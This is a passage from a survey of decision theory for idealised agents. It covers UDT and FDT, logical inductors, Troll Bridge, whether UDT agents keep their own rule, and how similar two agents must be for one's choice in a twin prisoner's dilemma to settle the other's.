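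3. For each program B that the agent could run next, keep the proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs B, its payoff is u". The share of these proofs that give a particular u is the probability of that payoff if the agent runs B.
4. Run the program with the highest expected payoff.

These probabilities are defined even for programs that the agent will not run, because a valid proof can start from a false supposition. The last step, choosing a program, is Wei Dai's idea from a proposed revision called UDT2. It also lets the agent treat different kinds of bet differently. With equal weights, the best program in Slepnev's game with Omega pays without using the digit, because in the theory where the digit is even, a program that would refuse if the digit were odd misses the $10,000 prize. For an ordinary bet, the best program calculates the digit and accepts only if it is even. An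 algorithm that chose only between the outputs "accept" and "refuse" would accept the ordinary bet without calculating the digit.

Preferring short proofs does not always work, since Slepnev's earlier example shows that a complicated world can make the natural proof the longer one. It also works better for a distant digit of pi than for the first digit. A theory in which the first digit is even contains a short proof of a contradiction, so it has short proofs of every possible payoff, which would make its estimates nearly meaningless. The workshop notes claim success only "given a suitable prior". They suggest including theories that the agent's creators did not yet know to be inconsistent, but do not explain how to weight them.

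### What a logical inductor cannot learn from experience

Logical inductors, developed a few years later, can learn how much to trust different kinds of mathematical claim. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two problems with using a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff of each action and then taking the action with the highest estimate.

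The first problem is that an agent never observes the results of actions it does not take. Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and one trader in the inductor's market starts with most of the money. The trader offers bets that apply only if the agent takes a particular note, and these set the expected payoff of the $5 note at $5 and that of the $10 note at almost nothing. The agent takes the $5. The bets about the $10 are cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat this every day, and the estimate for the $10 is never corrected. Commenters pointed out that an inductor that assigns probability 1 to everything already proved would solve this simple case, but that would not help an agent that can't prove what its actions lead to.

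An agent can test the prices by occasionally choosing at random, with a small probability ε for each action. It then learns that the $10 is worth more and takes it nearly every time. But random choices can be disastrous for an agent that makes many important decisions. The agent also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a security guard whose employer can read the guard's source code. The employer might not foresee or punish a rare random theft, but would never hire a guard who stole as a matter of policy.

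Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent takes either a $5 or a $10 note, and gets a large bonus, say $100, if a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent expects it to take the $5. The predictor cannot foresee when the agent will choose at random, so on those occasions the bonus does not depend on which note the agent takes, and taking the $10 always earns it $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and gets about $10 each time, when it could have had about $105 by taking the $5. For the same reason, it learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

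Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee the random choices. Suppose the agent knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, while a powerful predictor considers both equally likely. If the bit is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0, the agent gets a bonus of, say, $100.

| Agent's policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
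|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if it is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The last policy is best, but an agent that uses its knowledge of the bit will not follow it. If the bit is 0, no bonus is available, so the agent takes the $10. If the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0, so it takes the $10 too. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who accept a social disadvantage to avoid revealing whether they have a secret, so that they can keep a secret when they have one.

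UDT would solve this by going back to the probabilities it had before it learned the bit and choosing a policy from there. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its later prices do not come from updating a fixed set of initial beliefs on new evidence. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to supply one with a universal inductor, which represents uncertainty about which mathematical theory is true. The attempt fails because this inductor favours sequences that have short descriptions, and a short program can produce all the digits of pi. The inductor therefore predicts the digits well even if it doesn't know that the axioms of arithmetic apply, so an agent could not use its beliefs to reason as if it did not know a digit.

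### How early should the agent choose its policy?

Demski's recipe replaces the missing starting point with the inductor's prices from an earlier day, f(n), which the agent uses to choose its policy. Demski argues that this solves the 5-and-10 problem, because the agent occasionally tries whole policies at random and so learns what outcomes they lead to. The agent also pays Omega as long as the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n).

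The early stage also keeps learning, but more slowly. A digit that is too hard for it now may become easy later, and the agent will then refuse to pay. If f grows more slowly, the agent will pay for easier digits but take longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski regards this as a trade-off, because an agent that pays for easy digits has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously. One commenter thought an agent that ignores too much of what it knows could hand control to beings that do not exist, while one that uses too much could miss the chance to cooperate with others across a very large universe. Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one, but someone would still have to choose how early that stage should be.

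Changing f does not help in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. Crossing deliberately is safe. The agent still ends up refusing to cross, and Demski sketches why, again using Löb's theorem.

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. By now its inductor trusts proofs, so the agent would not have crossed because it expected to benefit. It must be crossing as an experiment.
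3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it.

From then on, the agent crosses only as an experiment, and each explosion seems to confirm its belief. A slower f only delays this, because the early stage eventually reaches the same proof.

### Would the agent keep its own decision rule?

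One test of a decision theory is whether agents that follow it would choose to keep it, since an agent that would rather follow a different theory has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove in *Understanding Trust* that, under certain assumptions, some UDT agents would choose to keep UDT. They consider both UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, and UDT 1.0, which chooses only its action for the observation it has received.

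UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first press before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 chooses green twice. If the agent knows which press it is making, UDT 1.0 will choose red whenever it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red.

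Demski and colleagues prove three main results, each of which concludes that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself.

| Version | What the proof assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1 | Payoffs depend on what the agent does, not on whether it modified itself to do it | One calculation settles every action, so the agent never has to trust its later decisions |
| UDT 1.0, simpler proof | The same, and the agent cannot get stuck with a worse policy as in the button example | The added assumption does almost all the work |
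| UDT 1.0, fuller proof | Limits on self-modification, and detailed knowledge of how good the agent's future choices will be | An agent with limited computing power would rarely have this knowledge |

The fuller proof is the most relevant to logical uncertainty, because the agent does not need to know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by the UDT 1.0 rule. The proof assumes that a self-modification can change just one later response, and that making the change is worth exactly as much as responding that way without the modification. It also assumes that the agent expects its choices for different observations to fit together. Finally, the agent must not underestimate the value of a later choice it does not yet know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

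A follow-up draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this last assumption. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than not doing so. The draft also argues that, under further conditions, the average error approaches zero if the agent can learn over many rounds. Like the guarantees for logical inductors, this result offers little reassurance to an agent that faces a single bargain.

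Demski and colleagues also describe how they would like UDT to treat uncertainty about calculations. In their example, an agent first sees some practice tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias initially equally likely. Omega then tosses the coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if the agent would have given up the $10 on heads.

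The agent should use the practice tosses it saw only if Omega's prediction takes them into account. If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%. If Omega instead considers what the agent would have done after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

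Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its calculations the same way. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so the agent should use what it has worked out since unless it has a good reason not to. They do not yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Sam Eisenstat suggested treating the inductor's entire list of prices as the observation. Demski and Martín Soto had also tried to specify an updateless theory based on logical inductors, but the resulting version of UDT was "not a very good one".

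### Is it better to update on every calculation?

Soto's objection to choosing policies early reflects a general trade-off between stability and learning. If an agent lets its decisions depend on a digit of pi, it can win ordinary bets but may break a deal it would have wanted to make before it knew the digit. If it ignores the digit, it keeps such deals but does worse wherever the digit matters. It cannot escape the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned, and an opponent could exploit that dependence.

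Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, as long as it responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. UDT1.5 does this when it calculates the digit for an ordinary bet. But the earlier self still has to decide which later choices should depend on which facts, using its poor early beliefs. Two agents that start with different beliefs may choose policies that clash, as in a commitment race.

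A simpler alternative is to update on every calculation but stay updateless about observations. Such an agent pays Omega if Omega tosses a coin, but refuses if Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent can compute. It does not need probabilities for false mathematical statements, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. It loses in Slepnev's game, but supporters of this approach doubt that such games are common. They add that an agent that expects one can commit in advance to paying or build another agent that will pay.

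Calculations are hard to separate clearly from observations, however. An agent can calculate a digit of pi, look it up in a table or ask another program for it. Only the first is obviously a calculation, but the agent learns the same digit each way. It would be strange if the agent paid Omega after looking up the digit but refused after calculating it. Binding itself in advance does not avoid the original difficulty either, because the agent must do this before it has thought much about the situation, when its beliefs are least reliable.

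Slepnev's game may be rare, but the same problem can arise in ordinary bargaining. In the demand game, an agent that works out that a human will write 9, and takes this as given, gets 1 out of 10. An agent that updates on all its calculations can always be exploited this way if its opponents know how it decides. A logical prior could lead it to refuse, but only if its early beliefs already gave a reasonable picture of how its opponents would respond to a refusal.

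The case for a logical prior is strongest when the unknown fact is a single distant digit, because an agent can easily give equal weight to odd and even, and hardly anything else it believes depends on the answer. Another agent's program is much harder to handle this way, because the prior would need probabilities for how that program would respond to each policy the first agent might choose. UDT1.5 could use such probabilities but does not supply them, and a logical inductor's early probabilities may be badly wrong about an unfamiliar program.

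## How similar must another agent be for my decision to settle its decision?

FDT's reasoning is simplest when the other agent is an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who choose in separate rooms and know they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An FDT agent compares only the two outcomes in which both act alike, so it cooperates.

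Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the twins subjunctive dependence, which holds when two systems compute the same function. The systems don't have to share a history, since humans and aliens could independently build calculators that give the same sums. Correlation alone, like that between smoking and cancer in their lesion example, is not enough.

Few real opponents are exact copies. They may receive different information, run different code, approximate the same theory differently or face different payoffs.

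### Copies with different inputs

Wei Dai gave an example in which two copies have to act differently. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

In Dai's original version of UDT, the agent takes the number it received and works out what each choice would imply about the other copy. This method fails whichever implication the agent accepts.

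1. Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses A as well. By symmetry, if copy 1 chooses B, so does copy 2. Both options are then worth nothing.
2. Suppose instead that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and the other way round. Both options are then worth $10, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

The copies run the same program, but its output for 1 and its output for 2 are separate mathematical facts. This example led Dai to UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. There are four policies, and two of them make the copies choose differently. Both copies compare the policies and break the tie in the same way, so both might settle on "A for number 1, B for number 2". Each then follows the policy for its own number, and both get $10. If they had tossed coins instead, they would have averaged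 $5.

As one commenter pointed out, the original UDT could also succeed if its mathematical intuition subroutine happened to assume that the copies would follow this policy, but whoever wrote the subroutine would have had to solve the problem first.

UDT 1.1 succeeds because the copies break ties identically. Another commenter imagined two agents with different source code, labelled with a spade and a club instead of numbers. They might order the symbols differently, and then each could choose the policy the other had rejected. Dai concluded that if logical correlation alone cannot coordinate two copies with the same goals, it may not produce a fair outcome between agents with different code and different goals.

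Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, although their paper mostly ignores it for simplicity. Their formula has another difficulty: the function takes the agent's whole model of the world as an input, so two agents with identical code but slightly different beliefs compute it on different inputs.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether an agent that imagines FDT giving a different output for one problem should imagine that its outputs for other problems stay the same. If so, any small difference between two agents' situations means that one agent's decision no longer settles the other's. If not, an agent may choose an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

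### Different programs for the same function

One agent's decision can settle another's even if their code differs. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design, because only the answers have to agree. But an agent may not know whether another program computes the same function as its own. No algorithm can determine this for every pair of programs, just as none can determine whether every program halts. Even when the two programs do compute the same function, the agent may only be able to assign a probability to that.

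In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm, and so nothing to be uncertain about. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. It might work out the sum and then reverse the sign. Or a minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case both calculators run the same algorithm. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct.

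A commenter replied that the foreign calculator depends on the sum under either description. If 2 + 2 equalled 5, the ordinary calculator would display 5 and the foreign one −5. On this view, an agent using FDT needs to know only how the other agent's output varies with its own, and a twin that always does the opposite would be just as predictable.

MacAskill expects the same problem to affect any account of such dependence. If we have enough freedom in matching physical states to steps of a computation, many physical processes run many algorithms. If some part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice. This problem is serious for a theory about brains and other physical objects. It matters less when two programs are written in the same language and must each output "cooperate" or "defect", because the rules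 of the game then specify how to interpret the programs.

### Two approximations of one theory

Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, for instance by sampling a few possible outcomes or using rules of thumb. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin argues that this undermines FDT's reason for cooperating.

1. Two agents approximate the same ideal theory in different ways. Each does what the ideal would recommend with some probability, which depends on things like its computing power.
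2. The two approximations are different algorithms, so their outputs are separate logical facts. Both outputs depend on the ideal theory, but neither depends on the other.
3. An agent that counts only logical causation imagines changing the output of its own approximation. The other agent's output stays the same, and defecting always pays more, so it defects.
4. An agent that uses conditional probability reasons differently. If it cooperates, the ideal theory probably recommends cooperating, so the other agent probably cooperates too. If the two approximations are similar enough, it cooperates.

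Kollin uses "logical causation" to mean, roughly, that one mathematical fact comes before another and helps to prove it. Two facts are logically correlated if learning one is evidence about the other. Both agents in the argument are updateless, and they differ only in which of these relations they take into account.

Kollin compares the agent in step 3 to a CDT agent that regards a perfect physical copy of itself as literally itself. The CDT agent might cooperate with the copy, but it would stop if their rooms differed slightly in colour.

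In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe an FDT agent that cooperates with an opponent running "a close approximation" of its algorithm. According to Kollin, the paper doesn't explain why a close approximation would be enough. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full account of FDT will need a theory of when algorithms are similar.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model's output still depends on the output of the agent it models, only less strongly, just as a calculator is still good evidence about a sum even though a cosmic ray might strike it. This works for Newcomb's problem if the predictor is modelling the agent itself, since the prediction is then a noisy version of the agent's own output. Kollin accepts that FDT may take one box in that case. But an agent and its near-twin are both noisy versions of something else, rather than one being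 a model of the other, so changing one's output doesn't change the other's.

### How likely must a match be?

An agent that uses conditional probability needs to know how likely the other agent is to act as it does. Let p be the probability that both act alike, whichever act the agent takes. With the usual payoffs (the first row of the table below):

- Cooperating is worth p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p.
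- Defecting is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p.

Cooperating is better when 2p > 3 − 2p, which means p must be above 3/4. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares give their twins, cooperating is worth 1,000,000p and defecting is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, so the threshold is only 0.5005.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Cooperate if p is above |
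|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual payoffs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Dai's three-program tournament | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's twins | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | 0.5005 |

The more the agents gain from mutual cooperation, compared with what each gains by defecting, the less similar they have to be. So no single degree of similarity is enough for every game.

Cooperating is better than defecting only if it makes the other agent more likely to cooperate. Two agents can usually act alike without meeting this condition. Suppose each cooperates 95% of the time, independently of the other. They make the same move about 90% of the time, but an agent that defects still has a 95% chance of meeting a cooperator, so defecting is better. With the usual payoffs, cooperating must raise the probability that the other agent cooperates by more than 50 percentage points,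 while for Yudkowsky and Soares's twins an increase of more than 0.1 points is enough.

We can apply these figures to Kollin's argument. Suppose that each approximation follows the ideal theory 90% of the time, with independent errors, and that the agent considers the ideal equally likely to recommend either move. Both agents follow the ideal with probability 0.81 and both depart from it with probability 0.01, so p is 0.82 and the agent cooperates. With the usual payoffs, it cooperates only if each approximation is at least about 85% reliable. With the twins' payoffs, about 52% is enough.

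This calculation works only while the agent is uncertain about what the ideal theory recommends. If it learns that the theory recommends cooperating, the other agent has a 90% chance of cooperating whatever the first agent does, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.8. The correlation disappears, much as it did when the fast agent simulated the slow one, although here the agent has not learned the other's move. The figures also assume that p has a definite value, which is open to dispute.

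An agent that counts only logical causation could still cooperate if it thought both agents might be running exactly the same approximation. With the usual payoffs, it would need to assign this a probability above 1/2. Kollin considers such a match far too unlikely, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and any difference between the approximations breaks the logical link between the decisions. But for the twins in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a probability above 0.1% would be enough. Kollin's argument is therefore less decisive when the agents have less to gain by defecting.

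### Can an agent that counts only logical causation be rescued?

The most promising objection Kollin considers is that two agents might only approximate the ideal theory in complicated situations but follow it exactly in a simple prisoner's dilemma. They would then compute the same function in that dilemma, and each could treat its choice as settling the other's.

Kollin replies that the agents would have to divide situations into easy and hard ones in exactly the same way, because a single difference would make their functions different. This seems too strict, because Yudkowsky and Soares's formula changes the output for one input, so it should not matter whether the agents would agree about others. Kollin considers treating every situation separately, but doubts that agents can describe situations finely enough. Kollin also points out that real dilemmas are messy, and that agents will rarely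 follow the ideal with near certainty in the dilemmas that matter. The objection therefore works for simple games between agents that know they are both reasoning correctly, but not for most real bargains.

A second objection is that agents might converge on the same way of approximating a theory because each expects the others to choose it. Kollin agrees that this could make them more alike. But logical causation requires them to be exactly alike, whereas any increase in similarity helps when the connection is one of conditional probability. An agent with more computing power would also have to give up some accuracy to match one with less.

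The agents might not start from an ideal theory. Two developers could give their AIs a few basic principles, which the AIs could improve as they grew more capable. Small initial differences, or accidents along the way, might then make the AIs' choices less correlated. Kollin accepts that even agents using conditional probability might fail to cooperate in this case. They might also fail if they are too limited to notice the correlation. Neither possibility helps an agent that counts only logical causation, because AIs that develop separately are even less likely to run the same algorithm.

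Lukas Finnveden suggested to Kollin a more direct way to restore the link. Each agent knows that the other's approximation depends on the ideal theory, so it could imagine that it is choosing that theory's output. Cooperating would then seem to make the other agent more likely to cooperate.

This method fails against an agent that does not use it, because that agent still sees no link and defects. It may also fail when both agents use it. Each imagines that it is the ideal theory playing against an approximation, and expects the other to imagine a game between two ideal agents and therefore to cooperate. Each then defects, believing this won't affect the other, and both get 1 instead of 2. Kollin leaves open whether a more precise version would work.

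Different payoffs create a similar problem even for ideal agents. If Alice has more to gain than Bob, they face different decisions, so their choices are outputs for different inputs. They can solve this by choosing a policy as if neither knew which position it would occupy, such as "cooperate as Alice and cooperate as Bob". UDT 1.1 uses this method for numbered copies. It works less well for agents that only approximate the ideal, because ignoring which agent has more computing power may require the stronger one to leave some of it unused.

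A commenter on Kollin's post objected to the whole argument. Agents include logical facts in their models of the world because these facts help them predict the results of their decisions. An agent need not use a separate fact for each exact algorithm, and different agents may find different models useful. An FDT agent could therefore represent itself and a near-twin with one shared fact, plus some random error. This would let it cooperate, but it would need a reason to choose that model over one with two separate facts, and FDT does not yet provide that reason.

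Kollin concludes that, other things being equal, conditional probability is the better choice for people who already want their updateless theory to cooperate with similar opponents. This does not show that such a theory is better overall, and Kollin considers it unclear what to learn from Troll Bridge, where conditional probability seems to do worse.

### Where to draw the boundary

Under the strictest criterion, an agent's decision settles another's only if both agents compute the same function. This easily explains why the agent's decision settles that of an exact copy, but it excludes a near-twin that agrees with the agent in almost every case.

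In an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Nate Soares proposed looking at the fragment of a person's reasoning that makes a particular decision, rather than the whole person. A stag hunt is a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. If Soares and Carlsmith both recognised that they were in a stag hunt, they would do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. Soares would say that this calculation controls them both, and that neither controls the other. If they instead had to make matching drawings that would amuse a child, they would probably fail, because a drawing depends on much more of each person.

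This boundary explains how people who differ in most respects can still have linked choices. It works best for people who have already settled on a way of deciding. Soares accepts that someone still torn over Newcomb's problem is using far more of their personality to decide, so fewer other agents share the relevant fragment. The agents must also be able to tell which fragment they share.

Vladimir Nesov would base the answer on what the agents know in common about each other. They could use this knowledge to build a shared decision procedure, which he calls an adjudicator, and each agent could let it influence its actions. Because the adjudicator belongs to neither agent, their own programs can be very different. Nesov considers it much easier for agents to have some knowledge in common than for each to know the other's entire algorithm.

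Nesov's proposal is to construct a similarity between the agents rather than look for an existing one. But the adjudicator settles an agent's choice only if the agent follows its answer, and an agent that ignores the answer and defects gains 1 if the other follows it. The proposal therefore depends on each agent being able to verify that the other is committed to following the answer.

The last option is to count only degrees of correlation instead of drawing a boundary, as Kollin's preferred agent does. Such an agent can cooperate with a near-twin without deciding whether their algorithms are the same. The usual worry is that it will also respond to correlations it cannot use.

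Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a letter about termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. A reliable predictor sends the letter only if the agent's house has no termites and the agent will pay $1,000 on reading it, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying proves that the house has no termites. But paying does not affect whether the house has termites, so anyone who can predict the agent can take its money.

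Kollin's updateless agent avoids this mistake. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, and only means that the agent will lose $1,000 whenever the house is free of them. The agent therefore adopts a policy of refusing, even though it uses conditional probability. The termite letter is a good argument against ordinary EDT, but not against using degrees of correlation to choose a policy.

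### Predictors that do not run the agent's algorithm

MacAskill argues that a boundary based on algorithms also gives the wrong results in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor may not need to model anyone's reasoning. For example, the predictor may know only that the agent is Scottish, and that Scottish people tend to take one box while English people tend to take two. Or the predictor may paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and expect the agent to take it. Neither predictor runs the agent's algorithm, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, which would make FDT agree with CDT in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the problem FDT was supposed to solve.

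Abram Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replied that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

Demski's suggestion is more plausible if the agent knows what the predictor knows. An agent that already knows it is Scottish learns nothing more about the prediction from its own choice, so even an agent using conditional probability has no reason to give up the $1,000. The two approaches recommend different choices only when the agent's choice is still evidence about something the predictor saw and the agent didn't.

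MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations can change abruptly. In his example, a physical process makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the process is gradually made more like a person making a prediction, at some point FDT switches to recommending one box, even though the change at that point is tiny and the process is no more reliable than before.

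A threshold for p also makes an agent switch abruptly, but this is less troubling. When p is exactly 3/4, cooperating and defecting both have an expected value of 1.5, so an agent that misjudges p slightly loses very little. In MacAskill's series, the expected values jump. If the process is 99% reliable, then under FDT taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both on one side of the line, and $1,000 less on the other.

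An FDT agent could smooth out the jump by being uncertain whether the process counts as computing its decision. It would take one box if it thought the chance of this was more than about 0.1%. But this reply assumes that the question has a correct answer, which the example of the two calculators calls into question. Another reader of MacAskill's critique thought that a rough idea of logical similarity could still help people reason well, but accepted that the lack of a precise definition is a problem for anyone who wants to program FDT into an AI.

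### What the agent has to imagine

Schwarz objects that FDT links an agent's decision to those of too many other agents. An FDT agent evaluates an act by imagining that FDT in general recommends it, which would change what every follower of FDT does in the same situation.

In Schwarz's example, someone deciding whether to have children is certain that having them would make life miserable. They also have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably never have been born, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children.

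Suppose that never existing is worth 0, a miserable life with children 10 and a good life without them 15. An FDT agent has children if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its father's choice depended on the same output as its own. A CDT agent in the same position already exists whatever it chooses, so it has no children and gets 15.

Commenters replied that the father cannot have faced quite the same choice, because his own existence would then have had to depend on his father's choice, and so on back through every generation. The first ancestor whose existence did not depend on such a choice would have had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the agent needs only some evidence that the two choices were the same, not certainty. The disagreement is again about similarity, because FDT's answer depends on whether the agent's decision still settles the father's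 despite the difference in their circumstances.

Schwarz also asks why FDT agents must imagine a mathematical falsehood. An agent could instead imagine being the kind of agent that chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar alternative, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, but they reject it. The agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its real function makes predictions as if that function had changed, which brings back the original difficulty.

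Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats the need for a theory of such impossible suppositions as a separate challenge from FDT's counterintuitive recommendations. FDT could give better answers in cases like Schwarz's and still not explain how an agent should imagine its own function giving a different output.

Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others. If an agent values its twin's payoff as much as its own, then with the usual payoffs joint cooperation is worth 4 to it, joint defection 2, and cooperation by only one of them 3. Cooperating is better by 1 whatever the twin does, so the two don't have to be similar. But the agent would also cooperate with a stranger who always defects, if it cared equally about that stranger. It would get 0 for itself, while an agent that cooperates only when the correlation is strong enough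 would defect and get 1.

### People cannot read their own source code

The discussion so far assumes that agents can describe the programs they are comparing. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai points out that UDT requires an agent to have its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. The agent can then treat its correlation with another agent as a well-defined mathematical problem. People don't have this kind of access to their own minds, and Dai lists as an open problem how they should reason about these correlations.

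A commenter suggested that people may unconsciously have something like this access, as an intuitive sense of which minds count as "you". A theory might also allow an agent to be uncertain about its own code. Dai was not persuaded that the commenter's approach was close to a full solution.

People have to judge how similar someone else is from evidence such as shared training, past choices and the reasons each gives. Two people who have both read the argument for cooperating with a twin may expect each other to follow it. But either might defect because they notice that the other is likely to cooperate. With the usual payoffs, to justify cooperating, each needs to be more than 75% confident that the other's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as their own, and they have to judge this before finishing their own reasoning.

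## Is there a correct answer to how strongly two agents are correlated?

An agent that cooperates only when the correlation is strong enough needs an estimate of that correlation. Martín Soto argues that two agents can agree on every mathematical fact they have checked and still disagree about how strongly they are correlated, without either making a mistake.

Suppose Alice and Bob are about to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each has the other's source code, but the programs are about equally complex, so neither can compute what the other will do. Alice therefore relies on rules of thumb. If Bob's program seems to defect whenever it hits an error, she thinks it slightly more likely that he will defect. If the two programs have a similar structure, or the same training method produced both, she thinks it more likely that they will make the same move. In Soto's view, the correlation is only a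 pattern in these estimates, in which Alice gives a high probability to both cooperating and to both defecting, and a low probability to one cooperating while the other defects.

The question of what would happen under different laws of physics has a definite answer, because one can in principle calculate it from those laws. There is no such calculation for what would happen if a false mathematical claim were true. Soto asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if the second digit of pi were a 9. Someone who had seen a proof that a 9 there implies the theorem is false would say no, while someone who had not might say 50%. The answer depends on how much mathematics a person holds fixed, and nothing determines how much they should hold fixed.

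Alice needs one estimate of what Bob will do if she cooperates and another of what he will do if she defects. She will make only one move, so she can check only one of these estimates against what Bob does. Suppose two reasoners both think an opponent has a 10% chance of cooperating if they defect, but the first puts the chance at 90% if she cooperates and the second puts it at only 30%. With the usual payoffs, defecting is worth 1.2 to both, while cooperating is worth 1.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second. The second reasoner therefore defects. She could meet a thousand opponents, find that about 10% of them cooperate, as she expected, and never have a reason to revise the 30%. The first reasoner cooperates, so she will find out if her 90% is too high.

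Soto's claim is narrower than the idea that all probabilities are subjective. An agent with wrong beliefs about what programs output will eventually see evidence against them. Its beliefs about conditions that never come true are less constrained, but evidence still affects them indirectly. The agent doesn't know beforehand which condition will come true, so it applies the same rules of thumb to all of them, and a failed prediction about one can change its estimates for the others. It is an open question whether this indirect constraint is strong enough to make different agents agree.

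### A commitment that nobody makes

In Soto's main example, Alice is considering a commitment because it looks likely to encourage cooperation. Her experience with other programs suggests that something in Bob's code would make him respond badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob, meanwhile, works out that Alice might commit and concludes that he would reciprocate. Alice never commits, and they fail to cooperate.

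Neither has been proved wrong, because both predictions were about what would happen if Alice committed. This could happen every time they meet. Soto says that logical inductors with unsuitable starting traders can stay stuck like this forever, even as their beliefs about real mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. They get no feedback on these predictions, just as an inductor can go on undervaluing a $10 note because it never takes it.

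Making the commitment easy to understand might not help, because what is easy to predict depends on the rules of thumb used by whoever is predicting. Suppose Alice has already promised to cooperate with any agent that carries out a certain procedure, choosing this rule because she thought others would find it easy to predict. Bob's rules of thumb may suggest that carrying out the procedure would make Alice more likely to defect, so he doesn't do it, and again nothing shows that he was wrong.

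The first example is less convincing if Bob would receive the commitment as an input. His program's output on a given input is an ordinary mathematical fact, and Alice could in principle find it by running his program on a copy of hers with the commitment added. If this takes too long, there is still a right answer, though neither of them knows it. Soto's stronger conclusion, that there may be no right answer, applies when Bob instead responds to what he works out about Alice's actual program.

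### Can the two agents settle their disagreement?

Alice could try to predict Bob's reaction using his rules of thumb instead of her own. This may require too much computation, since his program is as complex as hers. She would also still face the same kind of question, because she has to estimate what Bob would conclude if she committed. Soto thinks this approach might still make a good outcome more likely. It seems most useful when Alice has overlooked something in Bob's code.

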